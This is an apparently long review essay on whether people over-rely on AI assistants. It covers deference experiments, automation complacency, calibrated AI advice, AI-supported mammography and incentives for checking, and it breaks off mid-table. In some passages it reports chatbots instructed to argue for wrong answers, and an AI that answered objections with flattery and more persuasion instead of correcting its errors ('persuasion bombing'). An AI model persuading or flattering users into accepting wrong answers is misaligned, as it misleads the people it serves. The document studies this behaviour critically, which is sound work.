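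Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler possibility is that participants trusted the AI. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever an answer had a better than even chance of being right, so someone who thinks the AI is right about films 70% of the time should answer nearly every question, even if her threshold hasn't changed. Participants had little way of knowing how badly the AI did on these particular questions, and their high confidence suggests they believed its answers.

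On this explanation, they overestimated the AI rather than becoming less willing to admit ignorance. The difference matters for design because users who overestimate a tool need to know where it fails, while those who have become less willing to admit ignorance may need a reminder that they can leave a question open.

### Warned users and hidden errors

If people defer because they expect the AI to be right, a warning and a run of errors should make them defer less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers warned them that the chatbot might not always be correct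 and asked them to think critically.

Jones and colleagues secretly told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

When students never learned the correct answers, 89% of those with the always-wrong chatbot adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with 90% of those with the always-right one. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

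A further experiment tested whether the chatbot could talk students out of a correct belief, using the question each student had been most confidently right about. With feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 21% of students and the always-right one persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results show that the alertness argument depends on errors being visible. Four errors in a row had no detectable effect on the answers of students who didn't find out about them. In the first experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they still went along with it.

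This may also explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters took more time with a weaker AI, since they were told about its performance and given feedback during practice. Most people who ask a chatbot for facts get neither, and they can misjudge how well they are doing. MIT News reports that in a study of people judging news with AI, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detection while their performance declined.

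### Help that depends on the AI being right

Deference can also go unnoticed when AI advice improves people's overall scores. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and a model together could outperform either alone on questions that ranged from specialist knowledge to spotting deception. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

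Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast as over-reliance. This is weaker evidence than the other experiments provide, because people did no worse with wrong suggestions than with none. Also, finding that one gain is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish that the two differ. The researchers also observed that people anchored on the model's first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is stronger evidence of over-reliance.

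The participants in all these experiments were students, university-lab volunteers or online workers. By contrast, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The article appeared in March 2026, but the data are from 2023. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

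Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 on product-development tasks that suited it worked 25.1% faster and produced much better work. The researchers also wrote a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, because solving it meant combining spreadsheet figures with interview comments. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

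Most consultants could solve the case unaided, but access to GPT-4, which nobody had told to give wrong answers, made them less likely to solve it. The researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases in their work.

### Why people defer

**Fluent and confident wording.** A chatbot states its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers, and users may take that fluency as a sign of knowledge. Jones and colleagues compared their conversations to a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The hint persuaded 17% of people, while the conversations persuaded 42%. In another experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. The chatbots' messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and they used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the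 human advisors.

So people clearly respond to arguments. It is less clear whether a confident tone is enough by itself, because none of these experiments compared the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant wording. Flattery may also matter, since users were more likely to end up agreeing when the chatbot flattered them in its first message. But Jones and colleagues did not control when the chatbot flattered users, and they caution that only a randomised test could show that flattery caused the agreement.

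MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* notes that some AI answers look credible even when they are wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was no less persuasive on the final question when it argued for a false answer (82%) than for a true one (76%). Careful readers could have found clues, because chatbots used less mathematics and fewer general principles when they defended false answers.

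Knowledge seems to help people recognize a false argument. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that a chatbot would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% confident in, but only 60% out of one they were 90% confident in. People who started with a wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds whether or not they were sure of it.

If checking is slow or dull, people may accept an answer just to move on. Xu and colleagues saw this on tedious tasks, where people used the model's suggestion as a shortcut. But in Shaw and Nave's study, people given only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). The time limit did more to hurt those who rejected the advice, because fewer of them found the right answer.

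Checking AI output can also become harder when users can only do it by questioning the chatbot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The more they objected, the more the AI tried to persuade them, including with flattery, instead of correcting the mistakes. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

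People who see an AI's answer before they start thinking about a problem may never think about it themselves. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat as soon as they saw a puzzle, and in Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically. But the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments all committed to an answer before they used the chatbot, and many still changed their minds, so forming an answer first does not always protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

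None of these experiments randomly assigned who saw the AI's answer first, which would be necessary to measure how much the order matters. Xu and colleagues come closest. They also had people answer parts of a question that the model had broken up, and found no sign that this helped only where the model was right. They attribute this result to people not having seen the model's answers, but they describe a method in which people saw its proposed answers to the parts.

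### From online quizzes to paid work

The user preparing her talk on bridges can look up a year in an encyclopedia, but Jones and colleagues' students were not allowed to use outside sources, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. These experiments tested whether people can detect an error by thinking about it. They provide much less evidence about whether people would check a fact if they could.

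The error rates were also far above normal. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong on about half of the puzzles, and the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was wrong on nearly every question. People who are used to better tools have little chance to adjust over six or seven questions, especially if nobody tells them the correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would be as unwilling to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right.

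Deferring was not always a poor strategy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 45.8% for people without one. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational.

Jones and colleagues' chatbots were instructed to persuade people, unlike an ordinary assistant. When the chatbots occasionally conceded the point despite this instruction, they persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with them. An assistant that readily admits mistakes when challenged would probably mislead fewer people, at least among those who challenge it.

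Stakes and knowledge are harder to assess. The experiments paid 10 or 20 cents per answer, and nobody's job or reputation depended on the result. On knowledge, the table compares how much accuracy fell when the AI was unreliable, and the last column gives that fall as a share of accuracy without AI.

| Experiment | Right without AI | Right with unreliable AI | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
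| Film details, no stakes (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% |
| Reasoning puzzles, first experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Consultants' business case (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | 84.5% | 60.0% and 70.6% | 29% and 16% |

People who knew more lost a smaller share, but the comparison is rough because the puzzle-solvers consulted the chatbot only about half the time, whereas people asked it about almost every film question. The puzzle-solvers would have lost more if they had consulted it as often. Jones and colleagues' finding that confident people resist better also suggests that knowledge helps, but the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so a student could feel sure of an answer without knowing the subject well.

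The consultants are the strongest evidence that expertise doesn't solve the problem. They knew this kind of work and still did worse with an AI that erred. But they were also new to the technology. Generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year when the working paper came out in September 2023, according to Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Consultants who have since seen a chatbot fail at similar cases might do better, or they might have grown used to models that usually succeed.

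The evidence for deference is strongest when users can't judge an answer and don't find out later whether it was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and that often nobody tells them when the answer was wrong.

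## The view that checking less is often right

Experiments on deference often use unusually unreliable chatbots. With a tool that is nearly always right, accepting answers unread can be the sensible choice.

Suppose the user preparing her talk on bridges needs 100 facts and can choose between two assistants. The first gets a quarter of its facts wrong. She spends 200 minutes looking up all 100 and catches nine errors out of ten, which leaves two or three on her slides. The second gets one fact in a hundred wrong. She checks nothing and ends up with one error. Her over-reliance rate is 10% with the first assistant and 100% with the second, yet the second gives her more accurate slides and saves her more than three hours.

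She needn't treat every fact alike, though. A check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the fact is wrong, *q* the chance that checking will reveal the error, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of the check. If she measures harm in minutes of her time, she should check a fact from the worse assistant when a mistake would cost her more than about 9 minutes of trouble. With the better assistant the threshold is about 222 minutes. A wrong year for the collapse at the centre of her talk might exceed that, while a wrong paint colour would not.

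A person who follows this rule isn't complacent, even when they miss an error. But people may not follow it. If their effort falls sharply as a tool improves, a weaker tool could still lead to better decisions, as it does in Dell'Acqua's model. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to measure whether people behave this way.

### Does a vaguer AI make people more accurate?

They consider tasks in which a person must sort cases into two groups, such as true and false statements. For each statement, an AI gives a probability *x* that it is true. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements given a 70% chance are true. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing *x*. It reflects every way people respond to the number, including working less hard or distrusting it, so a designer can use *V*(*x*) without knowing why people respond as they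 do.

Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a batch a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. The designer can show people these figures or blur them by showing 70% for every statement, which is also calibrated. Say people are right 62% of the time when they see 50%, and 86% of the time when they see 90%. With the exact figures, they are right 74% of the time on average. If people who see 70% are right 68% of the time, blurring lowers accuracy by six points. If they are right 78% of the time, perhaps because the vaguer figure makes them think about statements they would otherwise accept, blurring raises it by four.

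*V* is convex if blurring never helps, whichever figures the designer mixes. A convex curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. In this framework, a less informative AI is equivalent to a blurred version of a better one. The alertness argument can therefore hold only if *V* rises above such a line somewhere, so it fails if *V* is convex.

To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States in July 2024 and had each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied the probabilities, which the researchers calibrated against the known answers. Participants could search the web, and they saw the right answer after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

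People put in less effort when the AI's figure was decisive, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certain to be true than on those it rated 50–50. Yet *V* was close to convex, and a statistical test gave no evidence against convexity. The researchers then used *V* to predict how five designs would perform, and tested the designs on new participants, who made 80,000 further decisions.

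| Who decided | What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | One of three AI figures (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact figure | 72.3% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | Only the share of true statements among those left to them | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | The AI's exact figure | 74.9% |

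Hiding the AI's figures made people work a little harder, spending 48.3 seconds on each statement instead of 44.6, but their accuracy fell by about three and a half points. Reducing the figures to three levels did not meaningfully change their effort or accuracy. The researchers estimate that lower effort made people's own information less reliable on statements that the AI rated very likely false, but that this effect was close to zero when averaged over all statements.

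This is better evidence about accuracy than the recruiter experiment, but it covers only one task. Agarwal and colleagues point out that *V* need not be convex where effort responds more strongly to what the AI shows.

### People who overrated themselves

Participants relied too little on the AI when it gave a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%, and would have been right more often if they had copied it. Overconfidence may partly explain this, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

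Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1 points. The researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance, and it depends on further assumptions about how people combine evidence. By contrast, an earlier study found that professional radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight.

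These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people accepted obvious mistakes from chatbots, but the settings differed. Those chatbots explained or argued for their answers, whereas Agarwal's participants saw a probability with no explanation, read beforehand that it was calibrated, and could look things up. People may well trust a fluent argument too much and a reliable probability too little, although nobody has compared the two on the same questions.

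### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

The best design let the AI classify the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, a little under half of the total. This was 74.9% accurate, compared with the 73.3% that the AI would have achieved alone and the 72.3% that people achieved when they saw the AI's figures and decided everything. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements this way. Showing people the AI's figure on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its figure gave people little information.

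The same *V* can be used to estimate what a newer AI would change. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best division of labour would raise that to 86.7%, with people handling 13.9% of the statements. If people saw Sol's figures and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

No one worked with Sol in this exercise. The estimates assume that people would respond to its figures as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024, but people who knew they had a much stronger model might follow it more readily. Sol is also probably better than its score suggests. The researchers examined 20 of its supposed errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. For a task like this one, keeping people alert would therefore improve accuracy very little, and letting them overrule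 the AI could reduce it.

### Finding more cancers with less reading

Breast screening is a much more serious test of checking less. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

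Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, where the totals include cancers that came to light between screening rounds or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds figures from the trial's earlier analyses. Radiologists using AI checked less where it rated the risk as low. Overall, they did 44% less screen reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI.

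The evidence on cancers that screening missed is less decisive. These interval cancers appeared in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

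The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. According to ecancer's counts, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards (82 against 93), in groups of almost equal size. Some of the extra cancers may have otherwise been caught at the next screening round, at a worse stage, but others may be overdiagnoses that the women were better off not knowing about.

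Other prospective studies found smaller gains. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each scan found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. In another study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection by only about 4%. The Swedish trial used one AI system and one type of scanner, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

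Readers can also do better overall with an AI while doing worse on the cases it gets wrong. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The experiment was small and was designed to include far more AI errors than readers would normally meet. Still, those who favour checking less have to accept that readers will miss some of these cancers in return for finding more of the others.

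### The calculator precedent

People have stopped checking a machine's work before, apparently without disaster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words", as Rodriguez Louro (2025) notes in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*. Voinea, Mann and colleagues (2026) quote him arguing that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested.

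Research on calculators is reassuring, within limits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 and by Ellington in 2003, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators improved pupils' skills in calculation and problem solving. Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, from which the 1986 article grew, concluded that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to damage basic skills.

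The second, Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), reports separate results for tests that pupils took without calculators. Average pupils up to Grade 8 and high-ability pupils of all ages who had used calculators did about as well as those who had never used one, and low-ability pupils did better. Ellington had too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills or could transfer them to new problems. Since these pupils went on learning arithmetic in the usual way, the studies support adding a tool to teaching, but are much weaker evidence about replacing teaching with a tool.

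People don't check calculators closely. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. When it showed 1,994 minus 1,942 as 60 instead of 52, only 21% of those using it corrected the answer or entered the calculation again. On a harder division problem, 7% did. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice. In a later experiment, a reward for good performance improved students' accuracy overall but made them no more suspicious. This inattention usually does little harm, because an ordinary calculator almost never gets a calculation wrong.

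The usual reply is that a calculator takes over a much narrower operation than a language model. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do and what the answer means. Someone who asks an assistant for ten facts about bridges hands over the recall, the choice of facts and the wording. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this as offloading composition itself, but treats the claim that it makes generative AI more harmful than earlier tools as a hypothesis with only early support.

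*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, adds a second difference. A calculator is reliable within a limited domain and gives no answer outside it, whereas generative AI produces plausible output everywhere, with no sign of where it stops being reliable. This difference matters more than breadth in deciding how much to check, because people can safely stop checking even a very broad tool if they know where it is reliable. Agarwal's calibrated probabilities gave participants much of that knowledge. A list of facts in uniformly confident prose gives none, so the user with her ten bridge facts can't pick out the doubtful one and look up only that.

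### Where the argument runs out

The rule for when to check needs an error rate, and *V* needs a right answer. Much of what people ask of an assistant has neither. If the user wants ten ideas for her talk, a 90% chance that an idea is good means nothing until someone defines "good". She may care about originality, while the organisers want something that suits a lunchtime audience.

Checking an AI's answer may also take as much effort as doing the work. Sánchez contrasts mammography, where a radiologist can quickly inspect a highlighted area, with open-ended diagnosis, where judging an AI's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This might explain why 50 physicians in a trial scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez offers this only as a hypothesis, because the trial did not test it.

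An average error rate also misleads people when errors cluster. Suppose 2% of questions about bridges concern demolished ones, and the assistant gets half of these wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 1%, so a user who knows only that figure will rarely check its answers. If she then uses it to prepare a talk on demolished bridges, half of the facts it gives her will be wrong. Agarwal's model assumes that cases are independent, which excludes runs of related errors like this one.

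Real systems have failed in this way. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Another algorithm, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, measured illness by past medical spending, so it passed over many Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Clinicians who see patients one at a time can't easily notice such patterns, however carefully they check. Someone has to keep examining the results across many patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography AI at 12 British sites, the new data differed enough from the old that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

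Some people have a duty to understand a decision as well as to get it right. Sánchez endorses a medical ethicist's recommendation that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice with reasons beyond the fact that the system gave it, and that they record those reasons. A doctor who accepts the advice because the system is usually right may be making a good bet, but she doesn't meet that standard. The same applies to a judge explaining a sentence or an official refusing a benefit. Keeping a person in charge may well reduce accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result is 3.4 points lower when people make every decision than when the AI makes them all. That estimate doesn't include any effect of requiring people to explain their reasons.

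## Do people check more when they see more errors?

Suppose the user preparing her talk on bridges notices that the assistant has given the wrong year for a famous collapse. She may start checking more of its facts, stop asking it for facts, or correct the year and carry on as before. The argument that an imperfect assistant keeps people alert holds only if she checks more. Many experiments record only whether people keep using a tool after it errs. Someone who stops using a tool may not have thought any harder.

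Those who expect people to defer to AI predict that many users won't check more when they see more errors. Others think it is often right to check less, and they expect checking to rise and fall with the error rate, but they see no reason to want more errors.

### Failures that busy people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this question. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

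After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. This is only limited support for imperfect tools, because the comparison was between constant and changing reliability, not between good and bad automation. A tool that makes errors at a constant rate may stop keeping its users alert, even if that rate is high.

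The effect also depended on workload. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. Researchers also moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. People seem to focus on the tasks that aren't automated, which may be sensible when the automation is good.

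Merritt and colleagues also cite an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. As the alertness argument predicts, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still caught fewer than people who monitored by hand.

Users can also catch a larger share of errors and still miss more of them, because a less accurate assistant makes more errors. If the error rate triples, the share that users miss must fall to less than a third of what it was for fewer errors to get through. For example, someone who catches half the errors of a tool that is wrong 10% of the time would have to catch more than 83% of the errors of a tool that is wrong 30% of the time to miss fewer errors overall.

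Gegoff and colleagues tested a change of about this size. They had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 simulated missions, with advice from an aid that was right for either 65% or 90% of the missions. Participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. Those with the better aid decided faster and more accurately, so any extra vigilance the weaker aid produced did not make up for its errors.

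### The first failure and what follows it

Someone who has never seen a tool fail has little reason to check it. People tend to handle the first failure after a long run of correct performance worse than later ones, which is called the *first-failure effect*. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) studied two kinds of first failure. A decision aid that had always worked either gave wrong advice, which tests for automation bias, or gave no advice, which tests for complacency.

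Even mediocre tools often produce long runs without an error. An assistant that gets 5% of its facts wrong has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right, and one that gets 1% wrong has an 82% chance. Even after 100 correct facts, a user can't rule out an error rate of 3%. So she may relax without having ignored any evidence, and she will be least prepared for an error when the first one appears.

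How a user responds to an error depends on whether she notices it. The students who argued with an always-wrong chatbot became harder to persuade only if someone told them the right answers. But even when people know about a failure, they may not change their behavior much. MITRE (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which undergraduates had two computer tasks and could let an automated system do one of them, sorting characters into letters and numbers. The system was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of the undergraduates used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, and the share did not fall after the system failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

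These pilots kept using the automation as before, but they may have watched it more closely while it was on. The figures cover only their use of the automation, not how closely they checked it.

Other people react strongly to errors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. In one experiment they describe, people managing a simulated warehouse each heard that their automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% judged it more accurately. So two users who see the same number of errors can draw different conclusions about how much to check, depending on what they expected.

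### When it makes sense to check, obey or ignore

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people did one task by hand while an imperfect system raised alarms about another. When the share of alarms that were genuine fell by ten percentage points, the share that people checked against other information rose by about five points, and the share they obeyed without checking fell by about seven. When the system was silent, a ten-point fall in its accuracy went with a rise of about nine points in checking.

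The direction of these results favours the alertness argument, but only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked when there was no alarm. Most researchers instead measured whether people followed the automation.

Missed warnings may also worry people more than false ones. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, people obeyed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of genuine alarms fell from 90% to 70%. They trusted the system's silence less often, by a similar amount, when the accuracy of those silences fell only from 98% to 93%.

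Schuler also sets out when it is rational to obey an alarm, check it or ignore it. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability *p*. A right response is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and checking costs *k* points but always reveals the truth. The expected results are

obey: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

ignore: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

check: 1 − *k*.

If *k* is 0.5, checking is best when *p* is between 25% and 75%. The person does better to obey the alarm without checking when *p* is higher than that, and to ignore it when *p* is lower. So as a system gets worse, a rational user first trusts it, then checks it, and finally ignores it.

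The middle range, where users check, narrows as checking takes more effort. It runs from 10% to 90% when the effort is set at 0.2, and disappears when the effort is 1 or more. At that level, a user would go straight from trusting the tool to ignoring it, and its errors would never lead her to check anything. If the bridge user had to visit an archive to confirm each fact, she would probably just stop using an unreliable assistant.

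Schuler tested 125 students on five versions of a system that warned of threats in drone images. The students could check the images themselves, but only by leaving a tracking task that also earned points. Over 100 trials, the students moved towards the rational pattern, sometimes giving up accuracy on threats to earn more points from tracking. Schuler cautions that the proposed strategy needs more testing. The students were told after every trial whether they had been right, which chatbot users seldom are.

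### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability falls below roughly 70%, or 70 to 75% as Zhang and colleagues cite it. The estimate draws on 16 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none. Participants in both groups could see all the raw information and knew that the aid could fail.

The aid could harm its users even though they could always have ignored it, because reading and weighing bad advice takes attention, and people sometimes follow it.

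The estimate is much less precise than its frequent use suggests. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. It put the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time might help or harm. It found no reliable relationship between people's performance and either the share of alarms that were genuine or the share of real problems the aid detected.

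The figure also depends on what counts as a correct output. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted all the times it had correctly predicted no conflict, and below 39% when they counted none of them. A proofreading assistant presents the same problem, because it can leave thousands of correct words unmarked and still miss most of the mistakes.

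With these caveats, people in Schuler's pooled data began to check alarms more often than they obeyed them blindly when only about 70% of the alarms were genuine. For silences, this happened when about 60% were correct. Wickens and Dixon estimate that people would do as well with no aid at close to this level of reliability, so a tool with enough errors to keep its users alert may not help them much. Smaller increases in the error rate also led to some extra checking, but the studies give little reason to think that making a good tool worse would leave its users better off.

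The threshold may not carry over to chatbots, because it comes mainly from studies of alarms and simple decision aids. Someone who wants one good idea for a talk could be happy with an assistant that makes mostly poor suggestions, as long as she can recognize the good one.

### Errors and the use of generative AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people reacted to a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. Their 577 American participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The errors were either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex.

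Participants then looked at new sketches and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. A computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the price, wrote a prompt and earned 50 cents if the diagram came out right. Because the bid did not set the price, people had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept its success rate |
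|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People would pay less to use the tool when it made more errors, and both drops were statistically significant. But large differences in the error rate had only a moderate effect on bids, which fell by 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20. People may have bid low for the better tool because writing a prompt takes effort, or because they doubted that their own prompts would work.

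Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. Earlier studies had found that people think less of a system that fails at something easy, and today's AI often fails at easy things while succeeding at things people find hard. But participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who saw errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of about 5 cents, so a smaller one could exist. In a survey, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more, and exploratory analysis suggested that these errors might matter more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

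They suggest that people may accept a tool with odd weaknesses if the pattern is clear, much as they accept that a calculator can't write a sentence. For the alertness argument, this means a few obvious blunders would not necessarily make users more careful than the same number of subtler errors. However, participants did not see the diagrams their own prompts produced until the end of the study, so they had no output to check. The experiment shows that errors make people less willing to use a tool, but not whether errors make them check its work more closely.

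### Does using a tool less mean thinking more?

A user who stops asking the assistant for bridge facts may compare two encyclopedia articles, ask another chatbot, or leave the facts out of her talk. Her use of the first assistant falls to zero in every case, but she evaluates claims only when she compares the articles.

Rejecting an answer can take as little thought as accepting it. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people with the less reliable aid rejected more of its good advice. This increase disappeared when the display showed in more detail how the aid had reached its recommendation, which suggests that people had been rejecting advice they could not assess. The same display did not stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting more bad advice, and they may have stopped reading the explanations.

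Extra time also doesn't prove useful thought. Zhang and colleagues asked students to sort shapes into two categories, sometimes with suggestions from an aid. One version of the aid was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, yet students took longer to reach correct answers with it than with no aid. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who spent longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, may likewise not have used the extra time for useful thought.

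Users who check can still miss errors, because they may look at a contradiction without noticing it. To test whether errors make people think, an experimenter would have to measure how often users check, how many errors they then catch and how much good advice they reject. None of the studies of generative AI described so far has measured all three at several error rates.

### Why rare errors make checking expensive

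As errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one. People searching images are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. This makes it harder for an employer to use pay to get every output checked, a problem Bastani and Cachon call the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

Suppose a firm pays a worker a bonus *B* for every correct output. The AI's draft is wrong with probability *e*. Checking a draft costs the worker *c* in effort and always allows her to correct an error. If she passes the draft on unread, she can expect (1 − *e*) × *B*. If she checks it, she gets *B* − *c*. Checking is worth her while when

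*B* − *c* ≥ (1 − *e*) × *B*, or *B* ≥ *c* ÷ *e*.

The table uses a checking cost of 50 cents and a batch of 1,000 outputs.

| AI's error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus | Total bonuses | Worker's total checking cost | Errors caught | Checking cost per error caught |
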